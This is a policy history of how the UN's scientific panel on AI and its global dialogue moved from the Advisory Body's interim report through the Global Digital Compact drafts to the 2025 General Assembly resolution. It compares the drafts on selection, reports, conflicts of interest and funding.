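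The idea of a panel returned in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. In July, Lewis Ho of Google DeepMind and ten co-authors described four possible institutions in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. One was a Commission on Frontier AI, which would build expert consensus on the opportunities and risks of the most advanced systems. The others would set safety standards, widen access to the technology and pool safety research. Ho and his colleagues expected the commission to face difficulties, partly because it would have little established research on such systems to assess.

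Most of Ho's co-authors worked on politics, law or policy, but one was Yoshua Bengio, among the best-known AI scientists in the world. Bengio did not serve on the Advisory Body, though he sat on the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board. Members of the Advisory Body met with that board and with Bengio's institute, Mila, between the interim report and the Compact's first draft. These meetings gave him or his colleagues a chance to argue for a panel.

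In August 2023, the *Foreign Affairs* article *The AI Power Paradox*, by Ian Bremmer and DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman, argued for a global scientific body that would advise governments on AI much as the IPCC does on climate. Bremmer later joined the Advisory Body and became a co-rapporteur, but he is a political scientist, not an AI scientist.

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, called for a body similar to the IPCC for AI in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. In October, shortly before the Advisory Body's launch, Suleyman and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made the same comparison in the Financial Times. They wanted an independent, expert-led body to tell governments what AI could do and what was likely to come next.

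In July 2023, before he chose the body's members, Guterres told the Security Council that he welcomed calls for a new UN entity on AI, and named the IAEA, ICAO and the IPCC as possible inspirations. The idea of a scientific panel was already circulating among UN officials, governments and companies when the members started work.

### The report that Bengio chaired

A scientific panel on AI safety was already starting work while the members wrote their first report. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the British government and its partners agreed to support an international review of the evidence on advanced AI, with Bengio as chair. Bengio writes in *The International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* that his mandate followed from a resolution by 30 countries and representatives of the EU and the UN. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks*,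 Pouget, Dennis and colleagues instead count 28 countries and the EU, led by the United Kingdom.

The IPCC also inspired Bengio's project, which covered the safety of general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can perform many kinds of task. Its advisory panel had experts from 30 nations, the EU and the UN. The first version of the project's report came out in May 2024, about six months after the summit, which was much faster than an IPCC assessment. It showed that scientists could review the evidence on AI without waiting for a General Assembly vote.

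Supporters of a UN panel could cite Bengio's report as evidence that the work was feasible and that governments would nominate experts, but opponents could ask why the UN needed a second assessment. The usual answer was that the report covered safety and involved a minority of states, while a UN panel would also cover benefits and give every country a voice in setting it up.

The Compact's zero draft refers to "national AI Safety Summits" and proposes inviting experts from government AI safety institutes to the yearly dialogue, but it does not mention the Advisory Body. Ideas from Bletchley may therefore have reached the Compact without passing through the Body's members.

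### Seven functions and no institution

The members did not propose a scientific panel, or any other institution, in December 2023. In the interim report they listed seven functions that international governance should perform, and left open whether one organisation or a network would do the work:

1. assess regularly where AI is heading and what its implications are
2. make different countries' rules compatible and base them on international norms, through a framework endorsed at the UN
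3. develop and harmonise standards and frameworks for safety and risk management
4. help people to develop and use AI across borders for economic and social benefit
5. cooperate on talent, computing power, data and open-source models
6. monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate emergency responses
7. secure compliance with norms and accountability for breaking them.

The order runs from "soft" functions, which require little from governments, to "hard" ones such as enforcement. The members thought states could set up scientific assessment within 6 to 12 months but would need more than three years for enforcement. Assessment was therefore a natural choice for the Compact, which governments planned to adopt only nine months after the interim report. The members had this timetable in mind, since they described the Compact and the September summit as "a pathway to timely action".

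Under the first function, independent experts would give policymakers evidence about the future of AI, "say every six months", much like the IPCC. They would have arrangements with companies for access to information and develop ways to measure AI's environmental impact. An observatory would coordinate research on AI's effects on work, education, health and peace. The members wrote that their own body was "in a way the start of" such a process, which would need proper resources and a host institution.

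This was close to proposing a panel, but the details were still confused. A table of more specific tasks lists "scientific assessment" as a twice-yearly review of AI policies, which is a job for lawyers and policy analysts as much as for scientists. A separate entry covers a report on cross-border risks. A third covers grading existing and future AI models from low risk to "untenable", which is closer to a regulator's work.

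### What reappeared in the zero draft

The co-facilitators issued the zero draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024) on 1 April, 102 days after the interim report. Objective 5, on AI and other emerging technologies, commits governments to establish an International Scientific Panel on AI and start an annual global dialogue on AI governance. Several other passages also resemble the interim report:

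| Interim report, December 2023 | Zero draft, April 2024 |
|---|---|
| Evidence from independent experts, "say every six months" | A panel with "six-monthly reports" |
| A horizon-scanning report on risks that cross borders | Reports that draw on national and regional horizon-scanning, plus early warning "as necessary" |
| Regular meetings to compare policies and agree on definitions | A yearly dialogue to build shared understandings, and a panel that helps with definitions |
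| Cross-border model training and testing, and liability regimes | Agreements on "cross-border training, testing, liability and settlements" |
| Concern about "missed uses" of AI as well as misuse | Concern about the "misuse and missed use" of digital technologies |
| Arrangements with companies for access to information | No equivalent |
| Incident reporting, emergency response and enforcement | No equivalent, apart from early warning |

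Whoever wrote the zero draft almost certainly had a copy of the interim report or had worked on it. Both include a scientific report every six months, which is unusual, since the IPCC takes years over an assessment. Both also use the uncommon phrase "missed use" and combine cross-border model training, testing and liability in a single passage. It is hard to believe that two groups independently came up with that combination. The shared references to standards, risk management and the needs of developing countries are weak evidence, because such phrases are common in UN documents on technology and two groups of drafters could have arrived at them separately.

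The drafters chose the softer functions and left out most of the harder ones, as well as access to company information. Their largest change was to turn a function into a named institution. The members had deliberately put off that step, so the drafters must have decided on it themselves, adopted it from one of the many earlier proposals, or learned privately what the members were planning.

### Who wrote the zero draft

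The Global Digital Compact had its own consultations on AI before the Advisory Body had any members. According to the timeline on the Compact's United Nations web page, an earlier pair of co-facilitators, from Rwanda and Sweden, held a session on AI in May 2023. The President of the General Assembly appointed the ambassadors of Sweden and Zambia as co-facilitators on 10 October 2023, sixteen days before the Advisory Body's launch.

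The co-facilitators explained several times what they would draw on in drafting the Compact. In February 2024 the Swedish ambassador, Anna Karin Eneström, mentioned the 2023 sessions and said that new consultations and written comments would inform the zero draft. Her speech, which the ITU circulated as *Statement by co-facilitator of Global Digital Compact* (Eneström, 2024), did not mention the Advisory Body. Later that month she and her Zambian colleague, Chola Milambo, sent governments a list of possible elements for the Compact. According to CADE's summary, *Possible elements of the Global Digital Compact outlined by co-facilitators*, the list had a heading for emerging technologies, including AI. The summary does not mention a panel.

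Governments and others had until 8 March to comment. The co-facilitators received more than 160 contributions that month, according to UNCTAD's *Global Digital Compact 'zero draft'* (2024), a set of slides for a UN meeting in Geneva. In their letter accompanying the zero draft, Milambo and Eneström (2024) wrote that the draft drew on "oral and written inputs" from the consultations, and again did not mention the Advisory Body. If a government or research group asked for a scientific panel in one of those contributions, the co-facilitators could have taken the idea from there.

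The co-facilitators' silence is weak evidence against the Advisory Body's influence. They work for the member states, and a draft is easier to defend if it appears to come from governments rather than from 39 people the Secretary-General selected. Governments could also have repeated in their own comments what they heard at the members' briefings.

A more direct explanation for the similar wording is that the Technology Envoy's office wrote the Compact's drafts on behalf of the two ambassadors, according to DENIC's *Developments in the internet governance environment April to July 2024* (2024). DENIC, which runs Germany's .de internet domain, publishes these reviews by Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor of internet policy who has criticized how the UN ran the negotiations. He gives no source for the claim and misdates the zero draft to the end of April, but the claim is plausible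 because UN staff commonly help co-facilitators with drafting. If he is right, the office's staff could have copied phrases from the interim report into the zero draft without any member asking them to.

The Technology Envoy's office also had an interest in the outcome. Under the zero draft, the General Assembly would establish a permanent UN office for digital and emerging technology. The UNCTAD slides describe this as the "formalization" of the Envoy's office, which until then had rested on the Secretary-General's authority. Kleinwächter reports that critics feared a "new empire" for digital policy in New York. A scientific panel would give such an office more to do, but this does not show that officials proposed it for that reason.

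### From the zero draft to paragraphs 56 and 57

The panel and some form of dialogue stayed in every draft, but governments and the co-facilitators removed most of the details:

| Version | Scientific panel | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 1 April | Reports every six months, early warning, help with methods and definitions | Yearly, for experts from civil society, universities, companies and governments |
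| Rev1, 15 May | Also covers emerging technologies and ways to reduce risks; no fixed interval for reports | A "Contact Group" of government experts that meets yearly |
| Rev2, 26 June | AI only; geographic balance; annual reports | Yearly, for member states, with contributions from others |
| Rev3, 11 July | "Within the United Nations"; no mention of reports | Governments and all relevant stakeholders; no fixed interval |
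| Adopted text, 22 September | Almost the same as rev3, with "Independent" added to the name | Almost the same as rev3, without a reference to the panel's work |

The wording closest to the interim report's appeared in May, in rev1 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024). The interim report's first function is headed "Assess regularly the future directions and implications of AI". In rev1, governments undertake to "assess the future directions and implications of AI and emerging technologies". Most of this phrase remained in the adopted Compact, which therefore reflects the Advisory Body's work, although paragraphs 56 and 57 do not credit it.

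Rev1 also changed who would take part in the dialogue. Digital Watch's *Revised version of Global Digital Compact draft made available* (2024), a summary by a service that monitors digital policy, identifies the new Contact Group and the panel's wider remit as the main changes on AI. The zero draft would have brought together researchers, companies, campaigners and officials. The Contact Group was for officials responsible for AI safety and governance, while others would contribute through separate events such as the ITU's AI for Good summit. This would probably have made technical discussions between governments easier, but it would have left outside scientists with a marginal role.

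In rev2 of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* (2024), the co-facilitators brought back the name "Global Dialogue", though the dialogue was still mainly for governments. They removed emerging technologies from the panel's remit and required balanced geographic representation. They also replaced the goal of scientific "consensus" with scientific "understanding". This more modest aim is sensible in a field where experts disagree, because a panel can help governments understand disputes it cannot settle.

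The United Nations' *GDC Rev 3* (2024), released in July, made the largest cuts. It removed the annual reports, leaving no commitment about what the panel would publish or when. It also dropped the dialogue's yearly schedule but restored the participation of non-governmental groups. The panel would now draw on existing "international" initiatives, where rev2 had mentioned only national and regional ones. This wording allowed the panel to draw on Bengio's report, although it did not name it.

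Paragraph 56 of the Compact, adopted in September 2024, commits governments to both institutions. It tasks the panel with promoting scientific understanding through assessments of AI's impact, risks and opportunities. It does not specify the number of experts, how the UN will choose them, how often they will report or whether they may recommend policies. Paragraph 57 leaves these questions to a new negotiation under two co-facilitators, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

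Governments accepted the panel but postponed the proposed global fund for AI. The zero draft and rev1 set a target of $100 million for the fund's launch in 2025. Rev2 kept the fund but dropped the figure, and rev3 only invited the Secretary-General to develop options for financing. In the final text, governments also asked him to take account of the Advisory Body's recommendations on a fund. They must have added this reference after rev3, when the Body's final report was nearly ready. The Compact therefore acknowledges the Body's work on the fund but not on the panel.

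### Which governments supported or resisted it

The available accounts cover opposition to the Compact as a whole in more detail than opposition to the panel. The co-facilitators sent out rev3 under a silence procedure, in which a text stands unless a government objects before a deadline. According to Kleinwächter, more than ten governments objected, including the United States, EU countries, Australia, New Zealand and Russia. The Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries, also objected, together with China.

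Critics of the Compact had different reasons for objecting. DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in July 2024* (2024) reports that Western criticism covered the chapters on data and AI, the proposals for new institutions, and the lack of support for the Internet Governance Forum, a UN forum open to companies and civil society. This suggests some Western reluctance about the panel or the dialogue, but the objections could equally have been about the new UN technology office or the plan to review the Compact. None of these accounts names a government that tried to remove the panel.

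The next round, in late August, was about other subjects. Russia and some members of the Group of 77, including India, Iran and Eritrea, objected to rev4 mainly because of its references to human rights and its condemnation of internet shutdowns, according to DENIC's *Current Happenings in the Internet Governance Context in August 2024* (2024). When the Assembly adopted the Compact, Russia and Argentina dissociated themselves from it, according to CEPA's *UN Avoids Surrendering the Internet to Russia and China for Now*. In UN practice, this means they let the text pass but declared that they did not support it.

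Outside governments, the South Centre (2024), a research organisation that developing countries set up, welcomed the proposal in April as timely because the panel could act as a global early warning system. The co-facilitators removed the words "early warning" from the next draft. CCIA (2024), an American trade association for technology companies, was more cautious. It asked governments not to create bodies that would duplicate existing work, to define how the panel and the dialogue would fit with other efforts, and to guarantee a role for outsiders.

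These reactions help explain why the panel proposal survived without its details. The panel offered developing countries a part in assessments that richer countries had dominated. Governments worried about cost or duplication could accept a short commitment more easily than a detailed one, because they could negotiate the terms later. A vague text was also quicker to agree on, and the co-facilitators had a fixed deadline in September.

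### What the dates rule out

The Advisory Body's final report and the Compact both call for a panel and a dialogue, but the panel had been in the Compact's drafts for 171 days when the report appeared. The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025) gives the usual account, in which the Compact included two of the report's recommendations.

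The Advisory Body's scientists did not originate the idea, since Canada and France had announced a panel five years before Guterres appointed them. The interim report may still have played an important role. It came out at the right time, it treated the Compact as a route to action, and some of its more unusual ideas reappeared in the zero draft. Most likely, officials in the Technology Envoy's office took the first function from the interim report, gave it the institutional form that others had already suggested, and put it into the draft. This explanation depends partly on Kleinwächter's account of who wrote the draft.

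Governments, companies or researchers may instead have asked for a panel during the consultations, and officials may then have used familiar language from the interim report to describe it. In that case, the members would have influenced the wording more than the decision. The two explanations could both be true, because officials would have found it safer to include a proposal that several governments had requested.

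Even the first explanation does not show that AI scientists were responsible, and no public evidence connects any of the nine with the passage on scientific assessment. Of the body's members, Bremmer had the clearest earlier commitment to a panel. The AI scientist with the clearest one was Bengio, who was not a member.

The Compact could also have influenced the final report. When Artigas presented the members' conclusions from Singapore at the end of May, they included scientific advice and regular dialogue, but both had been in the Compact's drafts for two months. The interim report had suggested assessments every six months, while the final report recommended an annual one, as rev2 had done in June. The final report also recommended holding the dialogue alongside existing UN meetings, which had appeared in rev1. The members were writing in the summer of 2024, when the drafts were public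 and the office that supported them was following the negotiations closely, so they had a good reason to recommend institutions that governments already seemed willing to accept. They could also have reached these decisions independently, since annual reports and meetings attached to larger conferences are common at the UN.

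## How governments turned the proposal into the 2025 resolution

In the Compact, governments promised a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI but left nearly every detail to a second negotiation. In November 2024 the President of the General Assembly, Philémon Yang, asked ambassadors Maritza Chan Valverde of Costa Rica and Héctor Gómez Hernández of Spain to lead that negotiation, according to *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025) from Spain's foreign ministry. The ambassadors met governments in January and February 2025. Everyone else had three weeks in February to send written comments, according to the calendar on the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* (2025) page.

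On 28 February the two co-facilitators used the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025) to summarise what they had heard. It gave the Panel a broader task than any later text. The experts would do horizon-scanning, give early warning about fast-moving technologies, and start research on what countries lacked. Governments had already dropped horizon-scanning and early warning from the Compact after its first draft. The co-facilitators cautioned that the paper did not necessarily contain wording for a resolution, and neither idea was in the zero draft they issued on 19 March.

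Delegations met five times to discuss the zero draft and three times to discuss rev1, which appeared on 15 May. Rev2 followed on 4 June, rev3 on 24 June and rev4 on 17 July.

### The proposal, the Compact and the two ends of the negotiation

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025) reproduced the zero draft's provisions beside its comments on them. The table compares that draft with the Advisory Body's final report, the Compact and the Resolution.

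| | Final report, September 2024 | Compact, September 2024 | Zero draft, March 2025 | Resolution, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the panel | 30 to 50 | Not specified | 60, in an Expert Committee of 20 and an Advisory Committee of 40 | 40 |
| Term | Three to five years for the first panel | Not specified | Three years, renewable once | Three years, with no mention of renewal |
| Nomination | By governments or by the experts themselves | Not specified | For the 20: by governments, other groups and networks of AI experts | Open call with published criteria, and "due consideration" for governments' candidates |
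| Appointment | Probably by the Secretary-General | Not specified | Secretary-General appoints 20, Assembly elects 40 | Secretary-General recommends 40, Assembly appoints them |
| Outputs | Annual report, quarterly digests, ad hoc reports | Assessments, with no schedule | Outputs "including one annual report" | One annual report, with optional briefs |
| Subject matter | Capabilities, opportunities, risks, uncertainties | Impact, risks, opportunities | Opportunities, risks, capabilities, impacts | Opportunities, risks and impacts, outside the military domain |
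| Secretariat | New AI office, with help from UN agencies | Not specified | Existing UN bodies, three of them named | Existing UN bodies, including an inter-agency working group |
| Funding | Unpaid members, no cost estimate | Not specified | Voluntary contributions | Existing resources and voluntary contributions |
| Frequency of the dialogue | Twice a year | Not specified | Once a year | Once a year, for up to two days |

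The Resolution is closest to the final report on size and term. It differs most on the number of publications, the secretariat and the frequency of the dialogue. The co-facilitators had already moved away from the Advisory Body's plan on the number of publications and the frequency of the dialogue in their first draft.

### Who would choose the experts

The method of selection changed in every draft up to rev2. The Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries, negotiated with China and wanted governments to run the panel. In February 2025 the Group of 77 (2025) asked for a structure like the IPCC's. Government representatives would form a plenary, member states would elect a bureau to direct the work, and independent scientists would contribute to working groups. On 14 March the Group of 77 argued that this structure would balance "political legitimacy and scientific credibility".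 It also "strongly" rejected the selection committee that the co-facilitators suggested in their elements paper.

The zero draft, published five days later, gave governments a smaller role than the group wanted. The Secretary-General would appoint the 20 members of the Expert Committee, who would choose the research topics and oversee everything the panel published. The Assembly would elect the 40 members of the Advisory Committee, who would contribute to the experts' work. All 60 would serve in a personal capacity.

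The zero draft divided the 40 elected seats equally among the UN's five regional groups, so each would have had eight. The 54 African states would have had as many seats as the 29 states in the Western European and Others Group. Elections might also have favoured candidates whose governments were willing to campaign for them, which is a poor test of scientific ability.

In rev1, the co-facilitators merged the two committees into a single panel of 40, according to CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). An Independent Appointment Committee of 20 would choose the panel's members. The Secretary-General would appoint half of this committee, and a new body of the Assembly, the Plenary on AI, would elect the other half from governments' nominees. The Plenary would also meet twice a year to discuss the panel's work.

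This design looks like an attempt to combine incompatible demands. It included a Plenary similar to the forum of governments that the Group of 77 had requested, though the Plenary would not have directed the scientists. It also had an appointment committee much like the selection committee the group had rejected.

Rev2 of the UN General Assembly's *Terms of Reference and Modalities* removed both bodies. Under this version, the Secretary-General would hold an open call and recommend a "closed list" of 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. Rev3 dropped the word "closed" but kept the method. *Final Stretch, High Stakes* (2025), from the civil society organisation Global Partners Digital, called rev2 a "clear regression" because it made the process more dependent on states and abandoned the appointment committee.

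That criticism is only partly fair. The Assembly gained the final decision, but the Secretary-General now chooses the 40 names it considers. His officials had played a similar role in choosing the Advisory Body. Outsiders lost the chance to check the officials' choices by sitting on an appointment committee. However, the Resolution lets the panel elect its own co-chairs, whom the Secretary-General would have appointed under the zero draft.

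Judging by the drafts, governments also argued over their own candidates. Rev2 and rev3 included a request that the Secretary-General give "due consideration" to nominations from member states. Rev4 replaced this with a request to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development, and the Resolution contains both. The Group of 77 is the most likely source of the restored words, because it listed "meaningful participation in nomination processes" among its priorities when the Assembly adopted the text. The restored words do not oblige the Secretary-General to pick any government's nominee.

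### From several reports to one

In its February and March statements, the Group of 77 asked for annual reports, quarterly digests and special reports, the same combination the Advisory Body had recommended. The group also wanted an executive or steering committee and suggested that a dedicated UN office could coordinate the work. Both ideas have counterparts in the Advisory Body's final report. The statements don't credit the Advisory Body, but the proposals are so similar that the delegates had evidently seen the report. Although the group includes most UN members, the co-facilitators left the publishing schedule out of every draft.

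The early texts set a minimum number of reports. The elements paper called for assessments at least once a year, and shorter briefs whenever the panel thought them necessary. The zero draft called for "timely and responsive outputs, including one annual report". According to CADE's summary, Rev1 kept this approach and added thematic briefs.

Rev2 changed the wording so that the panel's work "amounts to one annual policy-relevant but non-prescriptive summary report", which includes any thematic briefs the panel considers necessary. Read literally, this allows at most one report, with the briefs as parts of it. Mishra and Manger (2025), in *UN Reaches Consensus on AI. Now Comes the Hard Part*, read the adopted text more generously and describe the briefs as accompanying the report.

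The difference between the two readings would matter if a dangerous capability emerged two months after an annual report. The Advisory Body had proposed ad hoc reports for such cases. The Panel can publish a brief at once under the generous reading, but under the strict one it would have to wait for the next report or use one of its updates to the Assembly, which the Resolution allows up to twice a year.

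No public statement identifies who wanted fewer publications. The Group of 77 had asked for more. Cost is a plausible reason, because rev2, unlike the zero draft, also required the Secretariat to support the panel within existing resources.

The term "policy-relevant" appears in CADE's summary of rev1, and "non-prescriptive" appears in the text of rev2. The IPCC describes its reports in nearly the same way. Under these terms, the Panel could report that a common safety test fails to detect deception by AI models, but it could not tell governments to require a better test. This restriction removed little from the Advisory Body's design, which left policy to the dialogue.

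The list of subjects also shrank slightly. The Advisory Body had put AI's capabilities first among the annual report's topics, and the zero draft mentioned them, but from rev1 on the drafts listed only opportunities, risks and impacts. This may matter little in practice, since nobody can assess the risks of AI without describing what it can do. A reference to "model biases" was also removed after ICC asked what it meant and suggested replacing it.

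Governments left the experts to decide what to publish and gave themselves no right to approve the report. They can question the Panel's co-chairs during updates in the Assembly, which are held "to hear views". A plenary of governments modelled on the IPCC might have claimed the power to approve summaries line by line. On this point the Resolution preserves the independence the Advisory Body wanted, but it does not explain how the 40 experts should settle their disagreements.

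### Conflicts of interest and the limit of two

The Advisory Body had no public disclosure rule and its final report did not propose one for the panel, so the rule in the Resolution came from the later negotiation. The zero draft required every candidate to "provide full disclosure" of financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality.

Rev2 encouraged disclosure instead of requiring it, but extended it to "actual, potential and perceived" conflicts and called for members to keep it up to date. Three weeks later, rev3 made disclosure compulsory again but dropped the reference to potential and perceived conflicts. The UN General Assembly kept the obligation in the Resolution, under which candidates must disclose conflicts when nominated and members must continue to do so after their appointment. No public record shows which delegations weakened or restored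 the rule.

The rule does not require the UN to publish the disclosures, name anyone to assess them, or state which interests disqualify a candidate. A researcher with shares in an AI company could declare them and still be eligible. Even so, the rule improves on the Advisory Body, where the public could only guess members' interests from their job titles.

Rev3 also introduced a limit of two members per nationality and excluded employees of the UN system. Rev4 applied the limit to affiliation instead of nationality. A country with many strong universities could then have filled a large share of the seats with experts from different universities. The Resolution applies the limit to both nationality and affiliation.

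The nationality rule guarantees that the 40 seats go to experts from at least 20 countries. The Advisory Body would have broken this rule, since three of its members were American. Under the Resolution, it would also have lost Amandeep Singh Gill, who was both a member and the UN official in charge of the secretariat. The Resolution does not specify how to treat people with two nationalities, such as Virginia Dignum, or what counts as an affiliation.

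Such limits prevent the United States or China from dominating the Panel and stop a single company from placing several employees on it. But the two countries have a large share of the world's leading AI researchers, so the limits also exclude some of the people with the most direct knowledge of advanced systems. No statement from the negotiations shows which governments asked for the limits.

### Military AI, staff and money

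The zero draft did not mention military AI. Between rev2 and rev4, the co-facilitators turned a passing description of the Compact into an explicit restriction on what both new institutions could do. No public statement shows who asked for this change.

The excluded subject mattered to the Advisory Body, which had called for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The experts in its survey had also put states' use of AI in armed conflict near the top of their concerns.

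The boundary between civilian and military AI is also hard to draw. GPD warned that the exclusion could leave out "dual-use" systems, with both civilian and military applications, even though they have clear implications for human rights. A model that identifies people in satellite images can help a relief agency find survivors or an army find targets. The Panel can presumably assess the accuracy of such a model, but its reports may have to omit the model's use in military targeting.

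The Advisory Body had wanted a small AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the panel. The co-facilitators did not propose one. Their zero draft named three existing bodies whose staff could help: ITU, UNESCO and the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which had succeeded the Technology Envoy's office. Those names were gone by rev2. Rev3 added a reference to the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, through which UN agencies coordinate their work. It is the only body the Resolution names to support the panel.

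The Resolution provides no new money from the UN's regular budget. It encourages governments, companies and foundations to contribute voluntarily, partly to pay for participants from developing countries to travel. Rev3 added a requirement that the UN make these contributions public, which matches the Group of 77's request in March for full transparency about funding.

Publishing the donors' names helps outsiders notice a conflict of interest, but it does not make the income reliable. The Advisory Body had also depended on gifts, but it existed for only about a year, whereas the Panel's members serve for three years and must produce a report every year.

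### One dialogue a year

The Advisory Body had recommended two meetings a year. The elements paper reduced this to "at least once annually", and the zero draft changed it to exactly once. In March, the Group of 77 referred to a meeting "on only an annual basis", which suggests it would have liked more. Rev2 added the two-day limit.

Delegates disagreed more about what the meetings should produce. The Group of 77 wanted policy recommendations and "shared governance frameworks". It proposed separate tracks, one for governments to discuss regulation and one for academics, companies and civil society to discuss technical and ethical questions. ICC opposed separate tracks and asked the co-facilitators to return to the Compact's phrase, "governments and all relevant stakeholders". Rev1 used that phrase, which every government had already accepted.

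The promised outcome then changed with each draft:

- In the zero draft, the co-chairs would write a summary of the discussion.
- In rev1, they would also consult on a declaration for the Assembly to adopt.
- In rev2, a chapter on AI governance would form part of the review of the Compact in the Assembly's 82nd session, which begins in September 2027.
- In rev3, governments would negotiate a separate resolution on AI governance before that review.
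- In rev4, they would negotiate a declaration instead, which other groups could endorse.
- In the Resolution, the co-chairs of the 2027 meeting will hold consultations on "common understandings", which will feed into the review.

The plan for another resolution "proved to be a contentious point", according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel* (2025). The Group of 77 had wanted a "clear outcome". The final wording is a compromise in which governments will try to reach a common understanding, which can be very general, but do not promise a negotiated text.

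The Resolution omits some of the Advisory Body's more specific ideas for the Dialogue, such as sharing information about major AI incidents. It instead lists broad themes, including safe and trustworthy AI, human rights and human oversight. Rev3 added open-source software and open AI models to the list. Governments may still raise incidents under one of these themes, but the co-chairs don't have to put them on the agenda.

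Rev3 also expanded the passages on capacity-building, including help for developing countries in getting access to high-performance computing. About a week earlier, GPD had reported that the Group of 77 and China could not support rev2 and wanted institutions that gave priority to helping developing countries with their AI policies and laws. The group later described capacity-building as "first and foremost" among its core priorities. This expansion is the easiest change in the 2025 drafts to attribute to a particular group.

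### What researchers and companies asked for

Dignum was the former Advisory Body member who left the most detailed public record of what she wanted from this negotiation. Some of the requests that she and her colleagues had sent in before the zero draft fared better than others:

- They wanted scientific organisations, such as the international associations of computer scientists and engineers, to nominate experts. The zero draft invited nominations from "recognized international AI expert networks", but rev2 mentioned only member states and "other nominations".
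- Rev4 added the word "published" to the description of the selection criteria, as they had wished, but no draft required the UN to give reasons for its choices.
- The zero draft partly met their request for staggered terms, because the Expert Committee's first members would serve for only two years. The Resolution gives all 40 members the same three-year term.
- They did not get fixed annual funding from the UN.

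The first draft of the resolution was closer than the final text to Dignum and colleagues' ideas on nominations and staggered terms. Some of the wording did move in their direction, but other people had made similar requests and the co-facilitators did not explain their choices, so it is unclear whether Dignum and colleagues influenced those changes.

Some researchers commented on the zero draft itself. On 28 April, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) set out the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's plan in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*. All three specialise in international governance rather than in building AI. They wanted to give governments a stake in the findings without letting any one government block a report.

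Morse and colleagues proposed an elected council of 40 states, a committee of 15 to 20 experts, and four working groups. The experts would write an annual report based on six-monthly reports from the working groups, which could also publish on urgent topics. A state that disagreed with a passage could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the passage would require the votes of two thirds of the council. Morse and colleagues thought the IPCC's consensus process was too slow for an annual report.

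Morse and her co-authors argued that governments take more notice of a report they have approved, and they accepted some political interference in exchange for that influence. The risk is that 27 of the 40 states could rewrite an inconvenient scientific finding. The Resolution instead gives governments no say over the text and relies on the Panel's reputation.

The paper was stricter than the Resolution about the experts' independence. It would have barred anyone who worked for a government or company, or earned significant consultancy fees from one, from the expert committee. The Resolution requires candidates to disclose such ties but does not exclude anyone for having them. The paper would have allowed up to three people with ties to industry in each working group and given companies their own advisory council. Rev1, which came out 17 days after the paper, included a forum of governments,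 but the Group of 77 had asked for such a forum months earlier.

Business groups had more obvious success in asking that the panel draw on existing work. ICC proposed that the panel "synthesize, distil and collate" information from other bodies, such as the OECD and national AI safety institutes, instead of conducting research. CCIA (2025), the technology trade association, asked that it build on existing research. From rev1 on, the drafts described the panel's task as synthesising and analysing existing research.

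The final report had also asked the panel only to summarise existing research, so the companies' representatives were defending part of the Advisory Body's design. The Group of 77 agreed that the panel should summarise research, but in February it also wanted the panel to be able to commission studies where knowledge was lacking, particularly about developing countries. The adopted text doesn't give the panel that power. CCIA's request for guaranteed industry seats also failed, although company employees remain eligible.

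### Adoption and sponsorship

The co-facilitators had hoped to finish in June. In their letter accompanying rev2, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025) said they would start a silence procedure "shortly" after the next meeting. They didn't start one until 17 July, when they circulated rev4 as the "final draft" and gave governments until 1 p.m. the next day to object.

At least one government probably objected to the text. A month passed before it reached the Assembly, and by then its provisions on governments' nominations, the nationality limit and the outcome of the Dialogue had changed. No published source names any objectors.

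The UN catalogue entry for the General Assembly's draft resolution, dated 18 August 2025, lists the President of the General Assembly as the person who submitted it. Some commentary wrongly names the United States as the sponsor, perhaps because the United States led an earlier resolution on AI in March 2024.

The Assembly adopted the text without a vote on 26 August. At the same meeting, the United States cast the only vote against a resolution on the UN's cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. It was silent on the AI text, but in February 2026, when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members, the American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United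 Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

Other governments welcomed the Resolution for different reasons. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the European Union, said the bloc had consistently prioritized the Panel's scientific independence and the participation of non-governmental groups in the Dialogue. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, called the text a "balanced and forward-looking foundation" and thanked Kenya for negotiating on the group's behalf. He warned other delegations not to mistake the group's flexibility for a willingness to compromise on its core priorities.

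These statements help explain the compromise over the Panel. The European Union could point to experts who serve in a personal capacity and write their own report, while the Group of 77 could point to the Assembly's role in appointing them, their updates to governments and the provisions on capacity-building. In the UN's published summary of the meeting, neither delegation claimed to be carrying out the Advisory Body's recommendations.

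### Praise and criticism

Guterres "warmly" welcomed the decision in a UN statement issued the same day and called it a significant step forward. The Spanish foreign ministry, which like Guterres had an obvious interest in the outcome, credited the two co-facilitators' leadership with producing the consensus.

Mishra and Manger gave a fuller assessment two weeks later. Mishra worked for the Global Solutions Initiative, a policy organisation in Berlin. Manger led work on UN AI governance at Germany's foreign ministry but wrote in a personal capacity. They praised the Resolution for being unusually detailed, with explicit mandates and timelines, and thought it would give an equal footing to more than 100 countries that other AI forums had largely excluded.

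The praise for detail is fair when the resolution is compared with the Compact, but less convincing when it is compared with the earlier drafts. CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) found that rev2 gave fewer details about both institutions than the drafts before it. Later drafts restored only some of those details.

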